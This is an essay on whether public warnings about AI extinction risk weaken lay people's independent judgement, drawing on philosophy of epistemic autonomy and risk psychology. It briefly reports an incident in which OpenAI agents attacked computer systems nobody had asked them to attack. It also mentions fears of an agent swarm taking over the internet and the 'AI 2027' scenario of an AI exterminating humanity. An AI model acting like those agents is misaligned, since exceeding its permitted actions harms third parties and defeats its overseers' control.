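# Do expert warnings about AI risk weaken the public's independent judgement?

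## What is being asked, and how a loss of judgement would show

Expert warnings about AI risk are public statements in which scientists, company leaders or campaigners tell a general audience that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. People disagree about whether the warnings are true and about how they affect those who hear them. Some critics think that an alarming message from an authority leaves listeners with a conclusion they cannot assess. Defenders reply that nobody can judge a danger they have never heard of. Others doubt that independence is the right standard, since nearly everyone has to rely on experts for technical questions and can do so sensibly.

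### The warnings, 2023 to 2026

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contains no argument, probability or specific proposal. The organisation said it wanted to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took the most severe risks seriously.

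In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues at length that building a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) with methods like today's would kill every person on Earth. They hoped to rally "key decision-makers and regular people", and the book reached the New York Times best-seller list. Both belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI, its staff also put answers to common questions online, chapter by chapter. Readers who doubt a step in the argument can examine it, which readers of the 2023 sentence cannot do.

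Expert warnings reached their largest audience in September 2026. On the 8th Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Forlini (2026) reported that his post had more than 150 million views two days later. On the 12th Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up work on its own successors, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon agreed. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*,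 wrote that this was the week the safety debate "broke into the public consciousness". *How AI 'Could kill us all'*, an explainer on the consumer technology site Tom's Guide, told readers that millions of people now feared for the future of human existence.

Others had voiced Coxon's message before him. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared his departure with earlier ones. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing development. Lichtenberg offered two explanations for the difference in reach. The first was that public hostility to data centres had been growing all year, so Coxon's audience was already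 suspicious of the industry. The second was a cascade, in which people take up a belief because so many others visibly hold it, and stop weighing their own judgement. As Lichtenberg noted, a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the view counts do not show whether Coxon was right. They also do not show how anyone reasoned after reading him, or how many people saw a post, since one person can view it many times.

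### Whose warnings these are

In *Why Think for Yourself?*, a paper in the philosophy of knowledge, Matheson (2022) defines the experts in a field as the people most likely to be right about its questions, because they have the most evidence and are best able to evaluate it. By that definition, the people who warn about AI are experts in rather different fields.

Researchers know how the systems work, and Coxon's background qualifies him to describe how fast models improve. But whether a superhuman system would destroy humanity also depends on how governments, companies and armies would respond, and training models gives him no special authority on that. Much of his warning was about what his colleagues believe. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported his claim that the teams developing the technology "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. It also quoted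 a reply from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, who put the chance above 10% within ten years. Coxon was well placed to know what insiders think, but a listener who believes him has so far learnt little about why they think it.

Company leaders see unreleased systems and internal incidents that outsiders do not, but they also have money at stake. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's objection did not depend on Amodei being insincere. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya was blunter, calling Amodei's essay a case for concentrating power in Anthropic's hands in a post that Berkowitz quoted. Amodei had acknowledged that critics accuse the company of hype and of "regulatory capture", which means bending public rules to a firm's advantage.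 Coxon, by contrast, said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his equity vested and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation.

Finally, advocates work to change what the public and governments do. The Center for AI Safety lists both research and advocacy among its purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares have worked for many years on the theory of how advanced AI might behave, and they also campaign to stop it from being built. An advocate may know the arguments very well and still have a reason to present only some of them to the public.

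One person can fill more than one of these roles. In its list of signatories to the 2023 statement, the Center for AI Safety placed Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, under "AI Scientists", and Altman under "Other Notable Figures". A reader who goes by these labels alone will miss that all three ran companies with the same commercial interest in the subject.

### Judgement, autonomy and deference

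Independent judgement is the ability to weigh reasons for and against a claim and reach a conclusion that depends on how good those reasons are. Philosophers discuss a closely related ideal, epistemic autonomy, which means governing one's own beliefs by reasons one has and understands. Matheson adopts the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's 2013 definition of an autonomous person as someone who "judges and decides for herself" and who has the reasons, appreciates their significance, and could explain, if asked, how they bear on her conclusion.

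*Introduction*, Matheson and Lougheed's survey of the debate, cites two stricter definitions of autonomy. Elizabeth Fricker describes a person who takes no one else's word for anything, and Linda Zagzebski describes one who never believes anything on testimony. Neither philosopher thinks such a life is desirable, and Fricker says that anyone who tried to live it would be paranoid, cognitively lacking or incoherent. By that standard, every warning would damage autonomy, as would routine information such as a weather forecast.

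Goldberg's version leaves room for help from others. On Matheson's account, autonomy is compatible with dependence on others, and its opposite is "mere deference", which means believing something because a source believes it, without assessing the reasons oneself. Someone who first meets an argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, works through it and finds it good or bad has depended heavily on them without deferring to them.

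Matheson also separates questions about a subject, such as "Could AI cause human extinction?", from questions about whom to trust on it, such as "Whose view of AI extinction should I believe?" A listener who cannot follow the technical case can still think hard about whether to trust the speakers. Thomas Scanlon, whom Matheson and Lougheed quote, held that an autonomous person may rely on another's judgement as long as she can give independent reasons for thinking it likely to be correct and will weigh it against contrary evidence. The same survey reports Nathan King's view that autonomy lies between the vices of servility, in which a person hands all her thinking to others, and isolation, in which she ignores what others know. A warning could therefore do harm in either direction, by leading one listener to follow experts unthinkingly or by convincing another that every scientist who mentions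 extinction has an ulterior motive.

### What a warning is made of

The philosopher Alessandra Tanesini describes accounts that treat autonomy as freedom from interference, whether by outside sources such as the media or by inner forces such as wishes and impulses. An expert's frightening message might interfere in both ways, through the expert's authority and the listener's fear.

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations prominent and leaves others out. The 2023 statement listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, a comparison that brings mass death and international treaties to mind but leaves out how likely the event is. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) added a quotation from J. Robert Oppenheimer. Coxon used another frame in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026),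 when he told CBS News that AI development did not look very different from "Terminator". Amodei compared the outside evaluators he wanted inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, which makes the same danger look like a matter for inspection.

A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat to change what people believe or do. Amodei's passage on the captured internet is one, and he followed it with a three-step plan. Forlini complained that Coxon warned the public without explaining what they should do, and left people anxious and unsure.

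A source cue is information about who is speaking rather than what is said. The 2023 statement was close to a pure source cue because it consisted of one sentence followed by names and job titles. The Center for AI Safety reinforced this cue by telling journalists that three of the signatories had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and that 61% of Americans in a poll thought AI threatened humanity's future.

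Heuristic processing means judging a message by shortcuts, such as the speaker's prizes and standing or the number of people who agree. Systematic processing means carefully weighing the message's content. A listener can use either one, whatever form a warning takes. Someone can accept a long book because of the endorsements on its cover, and someone else can read one sentence signed by Hinton and spend a week finding out why he signed it.

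### Three effects that can come apart

When people say that a warning "worked" or that it "manipulated" the public, they may mean that it changed people's opinions, their ability to judge, or how much they depend on a source. These changes are separate. Suppose that Ruth, who runs a school office, thought the chance of an AI catastrophe was close to zero before she started reading Coxon's posts.

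Suppose first that only her opinion changes. She learns that people inside the companies are worried, takes that as evidence, and raises her estimate to 5%. She is as good at telling a sound argument from a poor one as before, and she gets her news from the same mix of sources. If the evidence turned out to be weaker than it looked, she would lower her estimate again.

Or Ruth's estimate might stay the same while her ability to judge the question changes. Suppose the warnings make her curious, and she reads an explanation of why engineers cannot simply write a goal into a modern AI system, then a critic who thinks the danger is exaggerated. She now understands which step of the argument the two sides dispute, but the new reasons roughly cancel out, so a pollster would record no effect. A pollster could also miss a decline in her judgement. Ruth might become so tense whenever the subject comes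 up that she can no longer follow a critic's argument to the end of a paragraph, and still give the same estimate.

In another version, she keeps her estimate and her skill but stops using the skill. Whenever a story about AI appears, she waits to see what Coxon posts and adopts his reading. She could assess the story herself, and would if he stopped posting, but she now depends on him more than she did, and if he made a mistake she would make it too.

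A researcher who asks people how worried they are before and after a warning measures only how their opinions change. Opinions can shift a lot whether people's judgement gets better, gets worse or stays the same. Knowing whether the warning is true would not show which of these happened, because people can copy a true belief without thinking it through, and even careful thought can lead them to a false one.

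### Signs of loss and gain

Evidence about judgement has to come from how people handle reasons. Five signs bear on it.

| Sign | Points to loss | Points to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to argument quality | Weak arguments persuade the listener almost as well as strong ones | The listener separates strong from weak arguments more sharply, on both sides |
| Search for opposing information | The listener avoids critics or stops looking for them | The listener seeks out informed critics and considers their reasons |
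| Confidence that matches knowledge | Confidence rises while understanding stays the same | Confidence follows what the listener can explain, and sometimes falls |
| Resistance to a later counter-frame | A new comparison reverses the opinion without any new evidence | The listener notices what the new frame leaves out and moves only for evidence |
| Ability to assess a new claim from the same source | The listener accepts or rejects the claim on the speaker's name alone | The listener examines the claim and can disagree with a speaker she trusts |

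Each of these needs a comparison with the same people before the warning or, better, with similar people who did not hear it. Many listeners reason poorly about AI to begin with, so poor reasoning after a warning does not show that the warning weakened their judgement.

Sensitivity to argument quality comes closest to the definition of independent judgement. To test it, a researcher can show people a sound argument and a flawed one for the same conclusion and compare their ratings. The flawed argument should support the warning in some trials and oppose it in others, because frightened people might judge arguments that share their alarm more leniently than sceptical ones.

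The amount of reading someone does afterwards is a weaker guide, because Ruth might spend hours on AI and read only people who agree with Coxon. An interviewer can check confidence more easily, by applying Goldberg's last condition and asking her why she believes what she does. "Lots of scientists are worried" is a reason of a kind. On Scanlon's view it may be enough if she can also say why those scientists deserve trust, but it cannot justify certainty about how a catastrophe would unfold.

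People may resist a counter-frame because they have thought the issue through or because they won't listen to anything. If Ruth accepts a comparison between AI and nuclear war on Monday, then drops her worry on Thursday because someone has compared AI to electricity, her first opinion rested on the comparison. If she stays worried, either explanation is possible. To find out which is right, a researcher also has to show her real contrary evidence and see whether her opinion changes.

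The test of a new claim matters most in politics, where a warning usually comes with a request. Berkowitz reported that, hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for a national testing law and a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. Ruth may by then be convinced that AI is dangerous, but the warning did not establish whether a chip ban would make it less dangerous or how much Anthropic would gain from one. If she still asks those questions, she has kept her judgement on the matter, whatever she decides about the ban.

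## The view that warnings take the place of judgement

In the weeks after Coxon resigned, several commentators complained that hardly anyone was asking the people giving the warnings questions like Ruth's. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, cited Coxon's appearance on CNN. When asked how AI could lead to extinction, Coxon pointed to that summer's attack by OpenAI's agents. Ball thought the obvious follow-up was to ask Coxon whether that was all he had. He also complained that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at a chance above 10%. Ball accepts that both men were sincere, but he thinks working in the industry makes people less reliable on the subject, while journalists and politicians assume it makes them more reliable.

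A month later, Ball went further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, arguing that the industry had imposed the whole story. He says technology companies have cultivated a myth of exceptionally clever men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that the public has few resources for criticising them. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only answer, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball proposes rejecting the framing and does not think arguing about the numbers would help.

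Michael Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argued in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that extinction warnings also advertise the product, "intentional or not". He granted that the risks may be real. But he argued that companies seeking trillion-dollar share sales need investors to believe their technology is extraordinarily powerful, and that a machine able to end civilisation should also be able to do routine work such as answering emails. A columnist had made a harsher version of the argument in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023), calling apocalyptic talk a marketing strategy. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) disagreed in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, arguing that a product that may make its buyers useless and possibly kill them has no appeal. Both could be right if the warnings put off customers and attract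 investors.

In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Natasha Lennard (2026) objects that industry leaders describe an approaching threshold that leads to either destruction or salvation, which leaves little room for concerns about data centres or military AI. She notes that the executives spoke up just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Like Serazio, she thinks her argument holds whatever the executives believe. Experiments can test whether extinction talk draws attention away from present harms.

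### The argument in four premises

Serazio's argument is about who profits from the warnings and Lennard's is about what they push aside. Only Ball writes mainly about how listeners think. But their complaints can be combined into a single argument that warnings crowd out judgement:

1. Lay people cannot check the claim. Nobody can look up how earlier superhuman AIs behaved, and the arguments about how one would behave are technical.
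2. The stakes make doubt feel reckless. If the warning is true and people ignore it, everyone may die, so a request for better evidence can look irresponsible.
3. Urgency shortens deliberation. A listener who thinks there are only a few years left, or a few months, feels she has to take a side now.
4. The warner also supplies the vocabulary, the scenarios and the remedy. Even a listener who tries to think the matter through does so with borrowed materials.

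If all four claims are true, someone who comes to believe the warning has mostly adopted another person's conclusion, and fear and haste make it hard for her to review it.

The events of September 2026 offer some support for each premise. Senator Bernie Sanders told *Newsnight* that when experts say this, you would have to be a "moron" not to listen. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), published in *The Nation*, drew two lessons from the latest reports: "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively." Its title uses the word "deniers", which usually refers to people who reject an established fact. As for urgency, Coxon said AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Amodei put his worry about the internet 6 to 12 months away.

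People who warn about AI have also supplied very detailed scenarios. Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes one from "AI 2027", a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In its darker ending, an AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then decides that people are in the way. In mid-2030 it infects almost everyone with biological weapons, which it triggers with a chemical spray, and drones kill the survivors. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the forecast, has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. The scenario lets readers picture an event they may never have been able to picture before. Each added detail makes the story easier to imagine but also less probable, because more things have to happen.

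The words used to describe an event can lead people to assume what the problem is before they have thought about it. Many reports said OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue", which suggests machines that escaped their makers. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who described the same episode as a security failure in which OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Someone who has only the first description will ask how to control machines rather than how to control OpenAI, which is the question Mitchell's description raises.

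### How a feeling can stand in for weighing

The premises describe a listener's situation, but explaining why she would stop thinking in it requires some psychology. Slovic, Peters and colleagues (2005), in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, distinguish "risk as feelings", a fast and instinctive reaction to danger, from "risk as analysis", which uses logic and scientific deliberation. They call reliance on such feelings the affect heuristic.

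*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) explains how people use feelings to judge risks and benefits. People's mental images of a thing, such as a nuclear power plant, carry good or bad feelings. When asked how risky the plant is and how useful it is, they answer both questions from the same overall feeling, which is quicker than working out the answers. A person who dislikes nuclear power therefore tends to rate it as both dangerous and of little use, although risky activities often bring large benefits.

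To test this, the researchers asked 54 psychology students in Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 things, including cars, pesticides and air travel. About half the students had roughly five seconds for each rating. If haste makes people rely on feeling, time pressure should strengthen the tendency to rate riskier things as less beneficial, and it did. The average correlation between the two ratings was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it (−1 would mean that higher risk always went with lower benefit). When the researchers calculated the correlation separately for each student, the difference was smaller (−0.45 against −0.33) and only borderline statistically significant.

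In a second experiment, they gave people information about only the risks or only the benefits, and ratings of the other side moved too. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated that experiment with larger samples in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* and found the same pattern, except that telling people a technology had few benefits did not make it seem riskier. If the same is true of AI, a frightening message could lower people's opinion of medical AI, for example, even though it never mentioned medicine and gave them no reasons to change their minds about it. The time-pressure result is weaker support for the premise about urgency, because people had only five seconds, while someone who hears that the world may end by 2030 has much longer to think about it.

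In *Probability Neglect* (2002), Cass Sunstein describes a different error. When a possible outcome arouses strong emotion, people concentrate on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. His clearest evidence is a study by Rottenstreich and Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid taking part in an imaginary experiment. For some, the experiment carried a chance of a $20 fine, and for others, a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock.

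| What people might suffer | Median payment to avoid a 1% chance | Median payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 fine | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the chance was 99 times as large, the median payment was 18 times as large for the fine but less than 1.5 times as large for the shock. By analogy, a frightened listener might respond to Hubinger's 10% much as she would have to 1%, in which case she would not be using the one number he gave her.

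Sunstein's own experiment was less conclusive. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. When the risk was ten times as high, the average payment rose by 173% among students who read a plain description and by 81% among those who read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". The gap was in the direction he expected but was not statistically significant. As with the shock, the payments were imaginary.

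Probability neglect is also hard to apply to AI because Sunstein limits the charge of error to cases in which someone can assign a probability. Where nobody can, he says, people might do well to focus on the worst case. Ball thinks that Hubinger's number came out of thin air. If he is right, a listener who ignores it has not made a mistake, and a critic cannot complain both that the probability is unknowable and that the public neglects it. A weaker form of the complaint can still hold, because even someone who cannot tell 5% from 10% should react differently to one in a million.

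### How agreement can grow without new evidence

Most people heard about Coxon from other people. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) defines an availability cascade as a self-reinforcing process in which a belief seems more plausible the more people express it. The name comes from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A cascade grows when people who know little adopt a belief because others seem to hold it, and people who have doubts keep quiet or join in because they want approval.

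An invented example shows how the first motive works. Ten teachers are discussing whether a warning about AI is sound, and they start with even odds. Each has privately read one article of a kind that is right two times in three, so an article that supports the warning doubles the odds that it is sound, and one that opposes it halves them. The teachers speak in turn and say only whether they think the warning is sound. Each teacher counts every earlier verdict as another article, and if the evidence is evenly split, she goes by the article she read.

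Suppose that Ana and Ben, who speak first, both read alarming articles and that the other eight teachers read reassuring ones.

- Ana has only her own article to go on and says that the warning is sound.
- Ben has his article and Ana's verdict, which make the odds 4 to 1, and he agrees with her.
- Carla has heard two verdicts, which make the odds 4 to 1. Her reassuring article halves them to 2 to 1, so she agrees too.
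- Dev has heard three verdicts, for odds of 8 to 1, which his own article cuts to 4 to 1. He agrees with more confidence than Carla had.
- Jo speaks last. Nine verdicts make the odds 512 to 1, her article brings them down to 256 to 1, and she is more than 99% sure.

Carla's verdict is reasonable, since two articles in favour and one against do support the warning. Dev makes the first mistake by treating her verdict as new evidence, although she would have said the same whichever article she had read. When Jo speaks, the verdicts she has heard still reflect only two articles. If the teachers had described what they read, they would have found eight articles against the warning and two in favour, which makes the odds 64 to 1 that it is unsound.

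This group was unlucky in who spoke first. With the same rules and enough speakers, a group would settle on the wrong answer one time in five. A teacher who trusted only her own article would be wrong one time in three, so she is sensible to listen to the others. The group is worse off, though, because nobody else learns what she read. Kuran and Sunstein argue that joining such a cascade is not irrational, but that the resulting agreement is fragile because so little information supports it.

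The second motive would make matters worse. If Dev privately thought the warning was unsound but did not want to be called a denier, he might support it anyway, and Jo would mistake his support for evidence that the warning was sound. Her judgement would then suffer even though his was intact.

Kuran and Sunstein's main historical example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside a buried chemical dump. In 1978 residents became convinced that the dump was poisoning them, and Lois Gibbs, a local housewife, organised petitions and protests. The health department cited studies that had found no sign of leukaemia, but it gave residents figures without explaining them, and the figures "had no meaning" for them. People who questioned the danger risked being called accessories to a cover-up. The authorities eventually moved hundreds of families, and Congress passed a national clean-up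 law. Kuran and Sunstein maintain that nobody has proved the site was ever a significant risk. The residents relied heavily on one another, but on this account officials had given them little they could use to judge for themselves.

A cascade explains why people agree, while *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) offers a broader framework for how a message changes as it moves through society. Information about a hazard passes through "stations", including the scientist who announces the risk, the news media, cultural groups and personal networks, and each can strengthen or weaken the signal. People then act on what reaches them, and their actions have further effects. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, calls these effects ripples and notes that they can spread far beyond the original event.

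Many people and news outlets repeated Coxon's warning within two days. Hubinger reposted it with his own estimate, which he introduced with "I personally think", and 37.2 million views followed. According to Forlini, Coxon began a media tour the day he posted, news organisations put him in their headlines, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. Someone who saw the warning in a headline, on television and on Crow's page might count three sources instead of one, as Dev did. Hinton's agreement on *Newsnight* was better evidence because he had reached his own view of the danger years earlier.

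Amplification has experimental support on a small scale. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe a study by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the risk grew in the retelling. But Kasperson and colleagues set out to explain strong public reactions to risks that experts consider minor. With AI, some experts are raising the alarm themselves, so we cannot assume that the public has inflated a small danger. *Social amplification of risk: the media and public response*, an analysis of 128 hazard events, also found that amplification was systematically related to the characteristics of the risks themselves.

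### Whether reassurance does the same

An expert who tells the public that AI is safe also makes a forecast that lay people cannot check. She also supplies vocabulary, and a listener who learns to say "doomer" from her has borrowed a word just as much as one who says "denier". Ball concedes that the problem "cuts both ways", citing Demis Hassabis's forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so. He also complains that the British government under Keir Starmer seemed captivated by similar promises about the economy. The first and fourth premises are therefore objections to any confident expert, whether alarming or reassuring.

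The psychological mechanisms can also lower concern as well as raise it. Someone who likes a technology tends to rate its risks as low. Sunstein points out that vivid hopes, like vivid fears, make people neglect probability, which is partly why they buy lottery tickets. In the staff room, if the first two articles had been reassuring, ten teachers would have ended up calm by the same arithmetic. Kuran and Sunstein describe a person who is privately alarmed but pretends to be calm because an influential columnist thinks the worry is foolish. Enough people like her could lead a society to dismiss a grave danger.

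The other two premises apply more to warnings. A listener who wrongly doubts a promise may miss a benefit but can usually change her mind later, whereas one who wrongly doubts a warning of extinction may not get the chance. Sunstein also reports an experiment by Kip Viscusi in which people received conflicting information from government and industry about a risk. They gave more weight to the more alarming account, whichever source it came from. Even trustworthy assurances that a risk is tiny can increase concern, apparently because they make people picture it. It is therefore harder for an expert to calm the public than to alarm it.

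Warnings are the main source of urgency too, although a promise of cures within ten years also gives people a reason to hurry. People who are reassured that there is nothing to worry about, however, may never begin to think about the matter, and someone who has not deliberated at all is no better a judge than someone who deliberated in haste. Laboratory studies could test how much fear itself impairs reasoning, but the experiments on shocks and cancer risks do not settle the question. They measured how much people would pay, not how well they could tell a good argument from a bad one.

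### Bad motives and good listeners

Much of the criticism in 2026 concerned what the people giving the warnings stood to gain. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026) wrote that every time "doomers" scream, venture capitalists "toss in billions more". If he is right, the warnings have made AI companies richer and more powerful, which may be a good reason to regret them, but it does not follow that the people who heard them reason any worse. A householder who knows that a burglar-alarm salesman profits from talking about burglary can still look up the local crime figures and decide that she does not need an alarm.

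Listeners often allow for a speaker's interests. When a chemical manufacturers' association presents data to show that a dump is harmless, Kuran and Sunstein expect most people to discount the data and some to become more suspicious because of its source. How far a reasonable person should discount a warning from an AI company is a matter of probability theory. The accusation of self-interest was easy to find. Marcus, Ball and Lennard all published objections within a week of Coxon's post, though that does not show how many people looked for a reason to doubt.

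A speaker's sincerity does not protect viewers' judgement either. Coxon gave up his equity, and Ball believes that Coxon meant every word. A frightened viewer watching him on CNN could still have accepted his conclusion without noticing the gap between a hacking incident and the end of humanity. Marcus more usefully criticises the media for rarely separating what Coxon was in a position to know from what lay outside his expertise. A viewer who could make that distinction would have some protection against being misled by any speaker, honest or not.

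## The view that warnings make judgement possible

Ball and Lennard worry about people who accept a warning too easily, but those who issue warnings worry more about people who have never heard one. They think silence has damaged the public's judgement more than alarm has. Some of their reasons for speaking out justify explaining the danger at length but would not justify a one-line statement signed by famous people.

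### A risk nobody has mentioned

Many people who fear superintelligence have preferred to talk in public about job losses or terrorism, which sound less strange. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, object that society will not stop a reckless race if it does not know that one is under way. Judgement also depends on hearing about the danger, since people cannot weigh the reasons for and against a claim they have never heard.

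ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI), has built its strategy on this argument. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, its founder Andrea Miotti and his co-authors Amadori and Alfour describe more than 300 meetings with lawmakers. They write that in most of these meetings, the lawmaker had never had extinction risk explained to them and had not heard of the 2023 statement. Miotti told The Philadelphia Inquirer, for *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, that there is a "massive awareness gap" among the public too. Scott Alexander agreed in his *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calling the public "information-starved" and noting that 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT.

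Alexander was writing in 2025, before Coxon's post. Few people who follow the news can have missed the claim since then, so this argument now applies to fewer people. People can also be aware of the claim without being concerned. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI. Some of the people who ranked it low may have heard the warning and disagreed with it.

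Miotti and his co-authors also say that one honest conversation is often enough to win someone's support. That may be because the case is strong and simple, or because the lawmaker has heard only one side, from a confident visitor, and doesn't know any counterarguments. The number of people persuaded can't show which explanation is right.

Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI researcher, wanted the public to have a different kind of information. He signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter from AI company employees who wanted a way to slow development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In his public comment, one of seventy that akrolsmir (2026) copied in *Pacing the Frontier*, Wolfe wrote that democratic decisions are impossible when the public and policymakers lack the information to make them.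 He wanted companies to reveal more about how they train their most advanced models, how they use them internally and what safeguards they have. Disclosures like these would give Ruth something to check.

### Silence also frames

The defenders argue that even people who have heard no warning don't have open minds, because AI companies advertise their products, executives promise cures, and film-makers have been telling stories about killer machines for decades. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares quotes from two interviews in which the questioners used images familiar from films. In one, Senator Ted Cruz asked Elon Musk about "killer robots annihilating humanity". In the other, an interviewer asked J.D. Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, adding that this need not be "the ultimate Skynet scenario", a reference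 to the AI in the Terminator films.

Miotti and colleagues accuse the companies of softening what they say in public. Sam Altman had called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and a US senator later asked him whether he had been thinking of jobs. According to Miotti and colleagues, Altman did not correct the senator and went on to talk about employment. Serazio makes nearly the opposite complaint, that extinction talk helps to sell the product. Both could be true if executives speak differently to investors and to senators.

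Even people who are worried about AI can frame it optimistically. "Pacing the Frontier" introduced its case for buying time with the words "To realize AI's potential". Soares said this treats AI as a grand good thing that needs a little extra care. He added that nobody would begin by praising the commutes a bridge might offer if experts disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was small or very large. The blogger thezvi, who reprinted the criticism in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought it too harsh but would have preferred the wording "potential upside".

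The optimists also have money. Miotti cites reports that Washington lobbyists received nearly $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. A campaign group that opposes pro-regulation candidates, with funding from OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm a16z, has raised more than $125 million.

Soares thinks one attempt to avoid alarm backfired. SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required annual safety reports from AI companies. Soares advised its drafters to say plainly that it was about extinction, but they did not, and the governor vetoed it. Soares says politicians mistook the bill for an attempt by big companies to shut out rivals because nobody had told them its real purpose. One of the drafters drew the opposite lesson, that a milder bill might have passed, and Soares admits the events fit both readings.

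At most, then, a warning adds one frame to the several that people already have. That helps Ruth only if she can compare them, and people who give warnings also leave things out. ControlAI, for example, campaigns only on extinction because it argues that a vague dislike of AI leads to half-measures.

### Treating people as able to cope

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that hiding one's real worry is dishonest and that listeners tend to notice. Much of their case is practical, but honesty also matters for autonomy. Someone who conceals an alarming belief to spare an audience has decided, without asking, that the audience cannot handle it. A doctor who hides a diagnosis to keep a patient calm also takes away the patient's chance to choose a treatment.

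Some readers want blunt warnings even when they doubt them. In the LessWrong discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, one commenter rejected the claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book but also objected to the euphemisms of the "AI 2027" forecasters, telling them there was "no need to protect our feelings". The forecasters had described the killing of nearly everyone on Earth, but in discussion they often said only that an AI "could move against humans".

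The same respect requires warners to share their doubts. Soares advised that when an official asks about the risk, people should start with how reckless the race is and not get lost in whether the risk is 25% or 90%. A commenter who leaned towards 25% replied that he could not honestly say "this should stop" without saying how, since a badly managed halt could make many outcomes worse. He compared this to Iranian leftists saying the Shah's regime should end, when so much depended on how it ended. An official who hears only that the race is reckless will not learn that worried experts disagree about this.

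### Fear that fits the danger

Fear can be a correct response to a warning, according to some philosophers who study emotion, although critics often treat it as a sign that something has gone wrong. In *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguish whether an emotion fits its object from whether it is good to feel it. To fear something is to see it as dangerous, so fear fits when the thing is dangerous and the fear is in proportion. A swimmer's fear of a strong current is fitting even if panic makes her swim badly. If she is calm because she has not noticed the current, her calm does not fit the danger she is in.

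A warning can frighten people without distorting their view. If AI is as dangerous as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, people who feel no fear have misjudged it, and reassuring them would make their judgement worse. David Clyde, who works on training models at OpenAI, wrote when he signed "Pacing the Frontier" that he felt "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown soon. If his fear is a reasonable response to what he knows, fear seems reasonable in other people who learn the same things. Fear may also be useful, since some research suggests that anxious people look for more information.

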